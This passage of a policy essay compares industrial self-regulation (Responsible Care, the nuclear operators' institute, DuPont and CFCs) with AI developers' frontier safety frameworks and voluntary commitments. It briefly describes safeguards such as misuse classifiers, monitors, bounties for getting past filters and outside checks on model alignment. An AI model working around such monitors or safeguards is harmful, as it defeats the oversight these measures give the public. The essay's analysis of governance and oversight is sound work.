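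Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, as the theory of shared reputation predicts, but so were companies that polluted more than others in their industry. King and Lenox suggested that these heavier polluters had the most to learn from the program and the most to gain from its protection. A member that had an accident could point to the program as proof that it had followed accepted practice.

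Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to other companies in their lines of business. The gap was modest, about a ninth of the typical variation in companies' yearly scores. In total emissions, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rate hardly changed. King and Lenox thought the program might have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

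The study does not firmly conclude that membership made companies worse. When it compared each company only with itself over time, members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak because it depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members might also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look more polluting at the start. Even with these doubts, the evidence still indicates that the program did not noticeably speed up its members' improvement.

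### How selection can mislead

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary program, and their reasons for joining can make a comparison of members with nonmembers understate or overstate the program's effect. Suppose companies with old, dirty plants join because they need help. They would have cut pollution by 2 percent a year on their own, and with the program they cut it by 3 percent. Nonmembers, which have newer plants, cut it by 4 percent. Members appear to do one percentage point worse, although the program raised their annual cut by one point. Suppose instead that the companies that join want publicity for a 6 percent annual cut they would have made anyway. Members will then appear to do two points better, even if the program changed nothing.

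The raw figures make Responsible Care look effective. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that between 1990 and 2000, toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year among participants and by only 2.6 percent among other companies. But these figures are weak evidence of the program's effect, because participants differed from other companies in size, products and legal obligations.

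To separate the program's effect from the reasons for joining, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for influences on a company's decision to join that were unrelated to the plant whose pollution they were measuring. Their example was Dow Chemical. If officials or neighbors press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, and when it joins, its Louisiana plant joins too. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana. If plants enrolled for reasons like this pollute less than similar plants outside the program, the program is probably the cause.

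In an early draft of the study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, participation in the program did not reduce pollution per employee on average, and in several versions of the analysis it raised toxic air pollution by 7 to 9 percent. In the final results, from a larger sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies over the same years, participants' plants released 15.9 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than statistically similar plants outside the program. That increase equals roughly four years of the average decline across the whole sample, where pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year.

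This method's weak point is its assumption that pressure on one plant does not affect pollution at another. The program would look better than it was if Dow applied in Louisiana what it had learned in New Jersey, and worse if Dow moved its dirtiest work from New Jersey to Louisiana. The study includes statistical checks on the assumption, but these cannot fully prove it. The study also had to use the number of employees as a rough measure of output. I trust the direction of the result, or at least the absence of any benefit, more than the 15.9 percent figure.

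King and Lenox had described a likely way for a program meant to reduce pollution to increase it. Before the program, outsiders could judge a company by how it responded to criticism. Once all the members had adopted the same codes, a careless company could look like a careful one, so it felt less pressure to spend money on cleaning up.

### Accidents were a different matter

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also studied work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They used data on 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies between 1988 and 2001, and again corrected for selection. They estimated that participation prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent.

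A second method, which matched each participating plant with a similar plant outside the program, showed a much smaller reduction, of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even that would have saved about $180 million a year. The larger estimate is also suspect because the first method showed a reduction of 5.75 in the narrower category of accidents linked to chemical processes or to violations of the program's codes, which is more than the reduction it showed in all accidents. Both methods still showed a drop in accidents.

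The companies' own losses are probably the main reason the same program reduced accidents but not pollution. An explosion destroys equipment, injures trained workers and stops production, so a manager who learns a safer procedure at an industry meeting has good reason to use it. Much of the harm from routine emissions falls on people downwind. A program with no penalties can spread useful knowledge, but it gives companies no new reason to act on knowledge that helps only others.

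The benefit seems to have faded. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) repeated the analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference in accidents between members and other companies. It suggested that the program had reduced accidents only in its early years and among its early members, or that the rest of the industry had since caught up.

### What outside auditors added

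Critics of Responsible Care had long asked for third-party verification. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer group, telephoned 192 participating facilities with nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. The association introduced voluntary reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the consumer group repeated its survey in 1998, a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

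The association then made outside certification compulsory. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported on Lenox's research, the industry replied that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and a security program with outside verification. Andrew King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited this research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

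The new system took effect in 2005, and every member had to pass an audit of its headquarters and facilities by the end of 2007, then renew its certificate every three years. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but the standard set no limits on pollution.

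Every member had to be certified from the same date, so economists could test whether auditors made a difference by comparing the change among members after 2005 with the change among other companies over the same years. If members' emissions fell by 10 percent and other companies' by 8 percent, the auditors could account for at most 2 percentage points. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) applied this method to 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) applied it to 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either, which suggests that King's optimism was premature.

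Auditors may still be useful despite these results. By 2002 the law already required 75 percent of what Responsible Care had originally asked for, up from 13 percent in 1988, so certification had less to add. The results also depend on what the auditors measured, because checking a company's paperwork will mostly improve its paperwork.

Research on other voluntary programs is divided. Economists have reached opposite conclusions about the EPA's 33/50 program of the 1990s, in which companies promised to cut certain toxic releases. Two of the better studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, found that certified facilities reduced pollution more than others. The difference in results is puzzling because the Responsible Care certificate was modeled on ISO 14001. One possible explanation is that companies choose to seek ISO 14001 certification, whereas the chemical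 association imposed its certificate on every member, including reluctant ones.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979, part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended stricter regulation and also told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of the institute, described its success as surprising. Before the accident, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, they all understood that another accident anywhere could shut down all their plants.

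In 2010 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how the institute works while considering whether oil companies should copy it. At that time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third of each team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection.

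An inspection took five or six weeks. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, where it watched maintenance and tested the operators in a simulator. It then wrote a report and discussed it with the institute's president. The inspectors did not use a checklist, because the institute did not want plants to do only what was listed. Each plant had to respond with a plan for fixing any problems, and the institute shared useful lessons with the other utilities without naming the plant.

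Each site also got a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year the institute's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out every grade. Anyone responsible for a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant shutting the plant down. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and another 40 to 50 percent got a 2. Chief executives had a practical reason to listen to their colleagues' criticism, since those colleagues might also offer to lend staff to a struggling plant. Regulation limited competition among utilities, so a utility that helped another run its reactor safely lost few customers.

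The institute's grades also affected the cost of insurance. Nuclear plants insure against damage and interruptions through a mutual company owned by the industry. Its staff could look at the grades at least once a year, and it charged the best plants less. A utility that left the institute would have had to show the insurer how it would get equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its coverage. The insurer therefore made this limit very expensive to drop, and no utility ever left.

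The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can close a plant, backed up the institute. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute and the NRC met four times a year, and the institute reported plants with serious problems to the NRC.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the regulator was necessary. From December 1984 the institute's inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including employees who slept on the job. The institute sent more inspectors and stronger letters, and met with the owner, Philadelphia Electric, but for more than two years this was not enough. The NRC ordered the plant to shut in 1987, and when the company submitted a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by the institute condemned the plan. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The episode did prove the institute's power, as people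 in the industry remember, but the institute got its way only once the plant was closed and losing money.

### Whether nuclear plants became safer

The institute's chief executive, Jim Ellis, told the oil spill commission that a typical reactor in the 1980s shut down automatically about seven times a year, but by 2010 the average reactor had no such shutdowns. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* also reports him saying that workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six and that output had risen from 63 to 91 percent of the maximum.

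It's much harder to say how much of this the institute caused. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare with members, a problem that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted about self-regulation in concentrated industries generally. The NRC also changed its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Higher output earns utilities more money, so they would have wanted fewer shutdowns anyway. The figures come from the head of the organization that they make look good, and they measure everyday reliability, which may or may not predict the risk of a rare disaster.

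Critics also doubted both overseers. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that some inspections lacked rigor and questioned whether an industry-funded institute could be impartial. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the NRC of neglect. It counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had still not made, some of which the agency had declared resolved as early as 1978. The public cannot easily settle the argument because the institute keeps its grades private.

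The arrangement has lasted. The institute helped write the government's latest report under the international Convention on Nuclear Safety, *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026). Davies (2026) reported in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* that five of the country's 95 reactors needed extra inspection after their 2025 ratings.

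After political opposition blocked regulation of coal ash, the toxic residue of burning coal, the EPA stepped back and electric utilities followed a voluntary action plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear reactors and belonged to the nuclear institute. It accepted demanding inspections of its reactors but failed badly with coal ash, so its general attitude to safety can't fully explain the difference. For reactors, it faced a strong regulator and an insurer that saw its inspection grades.

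### DuPont and the ozone layer

A leading company sometimes supports a law restricting its whole industry because it expects to sell the replacement for the restricted product. DuPont is the usual example, though people still dispute it. It was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light.

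DuPont disputed the science, but in newspaper advertisements in 1975 it promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. The promise resembled later if-then commitments, but it was flawed because DuPont would decide whether the evidence was good enough. The company also looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, then largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation had become less likely and the substitutes looked too expensive to compete with CFCs.

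British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if the market justified the investment. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

The cynical explanation is that DuPont had found a way to profit from a limit on CFCs. Patents on the main CFCs had expired long before, and many companies made them. Substitutes would be expensive and difficult to develop, which suited a company with DuPont's laboratories. But customers had little reason to buy them while CFCs stayed cheap. An international limit would create a market for substitutes and burden smaller rivals more than DuPont.

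The dates partly support this explanation. DuPont had known about the ozone theory for 12 years, and it supported limits on CFCs only when substitutes looked commercially promising. But it had no finished substitute to sell in 1986, and it still opposed a complete ban. It also had reason to fear that the United States would be the only country to restrict CFCs, which would have left the business to foreign competitors. A company in that position would want a treaty even if it expected to earn nothing from substitutes.

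New evidence also mattered. In early March 1988, three senators reminded DuPont of its old promise, and its chairman replied that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already thinned over the Northern Hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The prospect of substitutes made that decision affordable, but it does not explain the timing very well, because substitutes were no closer at the end of March than at the beginning.

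Whatever DuPont's motive, the public benefited. Governments tightened the treaty several times, CFC production has almost ended, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so producers could not escape the limits by moving there, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Some substitutes proved to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too. DuPont's 1975 promise had not stopped it from making CFCs for the next 13 years. The treaty made the safety gains last because it bound DuPont's competitors and because DuPont had something else to sell.

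### Which features go with less harm

King, in the article on promise and peril, thought effective programs had an outside threat to discipline members, impartial compliance checks, and a forum for changing the rules. The cases mostly support the need for an outside threat. Nuclear utilities faced one, while chemical companies in Responsible Care faced very little outside pressure. The oil spill commission found the same weakness in finance. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. Its chairman ended the program four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

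Independent checks alone seem less effective than King suggested. Responsible Care added them with no measurable effect. The nuclear institute's inspectors came largely from the industry and so were less independent than Responsible Care's auditors, but their findings could cost a utility money or reach an agency that could close its plant.

Self-regulation also works better when the organization that sets the limit would suffer from the accident. That could explain why chemical companies, without facing penalties, reduced accidents but not pollution. The US Navy, which also suffers from its own accidents, lost a submarine about every three years to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. After losing the *Thresher* in 1963, it began a certification program called SUBSAFE, and as of 2011 no certified submarine had been lost. Managers responsible for cost and schedule could choose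 only among designs that a separate technical authority had approved, and another office enforced the rules. A military can evidently restrain itself without an outside enforcer if it protects the people who do the checking, but the Pentagon has been cutting the office that tests its autonomous weapons.

The evidence for these conclusions varies in strength. The best-supported conclusion is that a program without penalties did not reduce its members' pollution. Two teams found this using different methods and data on thousands of plants, although they studied the same program and relied on the same government reports. The finding about auditors is also reasonably strong, but it concerns one kind of audit at a time when the law had caught up. Combining peer pressure with a regulator is plausible and fits several histories, but no study of the nuclear industry had a comparison group. King acknowledged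 in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that "we don’t know enough about how self-regulation is sustained".

Researchers could study Responsible Care only because a federal law made factories report their toxic releases, whether or not they had joined the program. King and Lenox pointed out that a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries. Members of a program in such an industry could miss every goal they had set, and outsiders would have only the members' own accounts of their performance.

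## What AI developers' safety frameworks say and why they were written

The Responsible Care codes required chemical companies to keep reducing their waste but set no level at which a plant had to stop. Frontier safety frameworks are more specific because they name in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

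### From a threshold to a decision

A model that can explain why a laboratory experiment failed can help a medical student, but also someone trying to grow a pathogen. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses this danger with an if-then commitment. If a model can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, a level of capability OpenAI calls High, the company will not release it without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

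"Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares what a novice could do with the model to what the same person could do with the tools of 2021. Without the fixed date, every new chatbot would raise the baseline, and the next one would seem to add little. OpenAI gives no numerical threshold for "meaningful". Suppose 5 in 100 novices could complete a difficult laboratory step with the tools of 2021, and 8 in 100 could with the model. Someone at OpenAI would have to decide whether that increase is meaningful.

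OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined criminal would try to get around refusals. The questions cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. For each test, OpenAI decides in advance which score would suggest that the model may have reached the threshold. A high score can lead to slower studies, such as having experts probe the model or watching people work with it in a real laboratory. OpenAI treats any result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since users may later find better ways to draw out what it knows.

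Easy tests are much less informative about a model's risk when it scores high than when it scores low. Anthropic (2026) described this problem when it announced the third version of its safety framework. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. The results don't show that the risk is high either, because answering questions is not the same as growing a pathogen. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to assess the risk more directly, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

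If a model reaches High, OpenAI has to choose safeguards and measure how well they work. It can argue that the model refuses to help even when users try to trick it, that monitors would catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. It must also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone who stole them could remove its refusals.

A Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

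OpenAI also defines a Critical level. A model reaches it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use laboratory equipment to carry out every step of making a biological threat without human help. OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI imposed both this restriction on development and the earlier one on release on itself, and it decides when the conditions for lifting them have been met.

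### Three frameworks compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | 2, April 15, 2025 | 3.1, April 17, 2026 |
| Main biological trigger | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon of catastrophic potential | Meaningful help for a novice to create a known threat | Help for groups with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
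| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Who checks | Outside reviewers in some circumstances, and a roughly yearly outside review of procedure | Outside testers when OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Outside experts as needed |
| Who may change the text | The board, on a proposal from the two officials who decide | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | "Corporate governance bodies" review each update |

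OpenAI's text is the oldest of the three. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to revise the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. At the end of September, the company was still working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out the early guidelines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for the company's legal obligations, repeats the two biological thresholds almost word for word but covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

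Anthropic's framework now works differently from OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists, for each dangerous capability, what the company plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the main biological threshold, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing protections. These include classifiers (AI filters that scan questions and answers for dangerous content), vetting for users who need exemptions, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. Anthropic expects these measures to meet its recommendation for the industry but does not guarantee this.

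Anthropic's plan for itself and its recommendation for the industry differ more at the next threshold. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon capable of as much damage as COVID-19, without recruiting one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even well-funded attackers could not reliably defeat. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers, but it declines to commit unconditionally to the industry standard. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the current policy, crossing this threshold does not by itself oblige the company to stop.

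Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an alert threshold below each critical level, so that a model should trigger an alert before becoming dangerous. When a model triggers the alert, staff work out how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan will usually consist mainly of safeguards, but if the model is far from the critical level, staff may simply move the alert threshold. A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case before release. The April 2026 version also introduced a lower biological level for attacks that would be significant but not severe.

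Outsiders have a small role in all three. Anthropic must commission an outside review of its published risk report only if it has cut important information from that report and a model either can automate AI research or has dramatically accelerated it. A model that crossed only a biological threshold would not trigger this requirement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its board, can request a review in other cases and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers may publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release.

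OpenAI went beyond its written framework in November 2026, when it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their task as independently evaluating the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. METR is now helping to check a company that adopted METR's idea. The assessments should give the public better information, but the 2025 framework leaves the final decision with the chief executive.

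### The Seoul commitments

Governments helped spread safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, and to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

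Four more companies signed the Seoul commitments later. METR listed twelve published policies, including Anthropic's May 2025 version. Google DeepMind had released its first framework four days before the Seoul announcement. The three leading developers therefore wrote their first frameworks before the commitments were announced, although Google DeepMind must have known the summit was coming. The commitments probably had more effect on companies that were behind these three.

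The Seoul commitments had no penalties and no inspector. They resemble the voluntary environmental programs that Thomas Lyon described as weak tools for governments that cannot pass something stronger. No government at Seoul could impose one rule on companies in so many countries, so the agreement may have added some restraint without taking the place of a law.

### The reasons developers gave

In February 2026, Anthropic listed four things it had hoped to achieve with its policy and judged how each had turned out.

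Anthropic wanted an "internal forcing function", a commitment that would make its own staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. None of the five motives from economic theory quite covers this, because the theory usually treats a company as a single decision-maker. In practice, a safety team competes with product teams for engineers and time, and it can argue more effectively if the company has publicly promised not to launch without its work. Anthropic considers the policy a success on this count and says it pushed the company to develop better classifiers, which it deployed with its other stricter safeguards in May 2025.

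Anthropic's second hope was for a "race to the top", in which competitors would copy the policy. A developer that fears the technology, but would hold back only if others did, has good reason to want this, because each competitor that adopts similar limits makes restraint less risky. A company protecting the industry's reputation would want it too. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs might also want it, since Anthropic hoped that the policies would inform laws.

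Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. This timing doesn't show that they copied Anthropic, because METR had proposed the idea to everyone, but there is some direct evidence of influence. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that a framework from Meta informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

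Anthropic also hoped that its thresholds would create agreement about the danger. When a model crossed one, the company would add safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Fear of harm explains this plan better than any commercial motive does, since a company gains little from proving its own product dangerous. By Anthropic's account, the plan mostly failed. The ambiguous biology results justified precautions inside the company but were too weak to persuade anyone outside it.

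Finally, Anthropic expected that some later safeguards would be too demanding for one company and hoped that governments would be ready to help by then. It cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable states is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic's situation is the prisoner's dilemma from the theory, where a worried developer needs someone to change the incentives for everybody. Anthropic concludes that governments have moved slowly and that American politics has turned towards competitiveness and growth.

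OpenAI gave different reasons. It introduced its framework as a response to a gap in the scientific study of catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2023). By 2025 its concern was more practical. It had considered its earlier models safe to release because they were not capable enough to do severe harm, and it expected that to change soon. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) also argued that early investment in safeguards would let the company "safely unlock" the benefits of its models. The framework has a chapter on building trust with the public, governments and other companies. Those aims are consistent with signalling, but also with the ordinary wish to sell a product that doesn't cause a disaster.

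Google DeepMind calls the safety of frontier models a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it. It argues that some safeguards will reduce the risk to society only if all relevant developers adopt them. Anthropic describes the same collective action problem. But Google DeepMind also says its framework "enables Google's AI innovation and deployment", and it weighs safeguards against their harm to innovation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), who announced the framework's third version, gave the more general reason that the company wants to stay ahead of emerging risks.

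### What the texts can show about motive

No framework gives pre-emption or raising rivals' costs as a reason. That reveals almost nothing about the companies' motives, because a company with either motive would have no reason to publish it. Anthropic also published its full list of reasons two and a half years after its first policy, when it was explaining why it had changed that policy. Dated documents help a little. In October 2024, Anthropic had already described its goal on the policy's update page as offering an example to other companies (Anthropic, 2026), so it did not invent the race-to-the-top argument in 2026 to justify the change.

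A framework's text is more useful for showing what a company would have to do. A company that wants a limit to restrain it, rather than mainly to make it look careful, will avoid loose wording, write a condition that outsiders can check, and make that condition hard to remove. By this standard, all three frameworks are mixed. They name their biological thresholds in advance, which gives critics something to hold them to, but their key terms, "significantly", "meaningful" and "acceptable", are loose. All three companies have also kept the right to revise their frameworks, and a competitor's conduct can affect what each requires of itself.

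An Anthropic employee defended the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast" in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the day the new version of the policy appeared. The employee acknowledged that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although readers could easily have thought otherwise. Whether or not anyone intended that impression, it has commercial value, because customers and recruits who believed the limits were fixed would have given the company more credit than the text justified.

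Anthropic's text contains some evidence against the charge that it burdens competitors. Its recommendations for the industry include trying to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. However, Anthropic gave up nothing by writing this, and the recommendation would not help a large rival at the frontier. Anthropic's requests to legislators are better evidence on this question than the recommendations in its own policy.

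### How researchers score the frameworks

The most detailed study is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), by researchers at the French nonprofit SaferAI. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the process. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent.

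The researchers also calculated that a company would score 52 percent if it adopted the best practices from all the frameworks. That suggests a limit to the race to the top, since such a company would still lack nearly half of what the researchers were looking for.

Almost no company set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept, specified a capability at which it would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks. A numerical limit might be a promise to keep the yearly chance of contributing to an attack that kills a thousand people below 1 in 10,000. If the company's experts then put the chance at 1 in 2,000, anyone could see that the model had failed. OpenAI defines how large a harm must be to count as severe but gives no probability, so "sufficiently minimize" could mean either figure. The companies could fairly reply that nobody knows how to estimate the chance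 of an attack that has never happened, and that an invented number would only look precise.

OpenAI's framework names a capability level, Critical, at which OpenAI promises to halt, but the halt ends once the company has written standards that it considers adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, judged it clearly better than its predecessor but "underspecified". The commentary objected that the sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

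These scores are limited because they depend on SaferAI's view of good risk management and measure only what a company has written. The study is already partly out of date, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have rewritten their frameworks since December 2025. Most importantly, a company can improve its score by adding paragraphs, much as Responsible Care's members could pass an audit by having the right management system. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, tried to reduce this problem. Its seven criteria, each graded from A to F, include whether a company is likely to comply with its framework and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The paper proposed this method but did not publish grades.

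The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted twelve companies that had published or updated a framework in 2025, but it did not grade the frameworks either. It warned that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. That is a problem for every framework, including one that would score 100 percent, because its safeguards depend on tests detecting the danger.

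### Judges in their own case

Critics object most to the same company defining the danger, choosing the test, interpreting the result and deciding whether the safeguards are good enough. A company with a release date and a close competitor has a reason to favor release at each step. OpenAI's leadership appoints its advisory group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of that company's framework, welcomed the lower warning levels and stronger security but called the new governance chapter thin. It concluded that the framework still relied on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

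Small allowances at each step can add up, even if nobody lies. Suppose staff have three chances to catch a dangerous model: when they choose the test, when they read the result, and when they judge the safeguards. If, without pressure to release, they would catch the problem 80 percent of the time at each point, independently, the model would get through less than 1 percent of the time. If pressure lowers the figure to 50 percent, it gets through one time in eight.

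Companies sometimes choose the more cautious option when they are unsure how dangerous a model is. Anthropic added its stricter biological safeguards although it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold that requires them. OpenAI reports that it has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. These choices were burdensome and count in the companies' favor, but the frameworks left them to the companies' discretion, so a later chief executive could choose differently.

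The developers reply that early rules have to stay flexible, and they have good examples. Anthropic's first policy required a full set of tests every three months, which the company found made teams rush. Anthropic once missed the deadline by three days while trying to improve the tests. It also found lists of required controls too rigid for future models. Its threshold for automated AI research has been especially hard to define, and the company revised it in April and July 2026. Google DeepMind argues that it cannot always know in advance which safeguards a future model will need, so it may wait to choose them until the model reaches the threshold. OpenAI has called its framework a "living document" since 2023.

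This is a good argument for letting someone change the tests, but not for letting the company judge the results. The NIH, not the laboratories, repeatedly changed the guidelines for recombinant DNA. Inspectors from the nuclear operators' institute worked without a checklist, yet no utility graded its own reactors. Judging AI from outside would be difficult because few people outside the companies understand the newest models and the companies guard their secrets, but those are reasons to train more outsiders and give them access.

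In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

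## What AI developers did when their own limits became costly

A safety promise usually has little effect on an AI company's business until a safeguard delays a product, a rival pulls ahead or a large customer objects. By late 2026 the leading developers had faced several such situations, so outsiders can compare their actions with their written promises.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. They faced no penalty for breaking the commitments, and nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept them.

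*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

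The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored nothing. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9 percent, but no company met all three indicators, so the five that scored anything could not have lifted the average above 21.)

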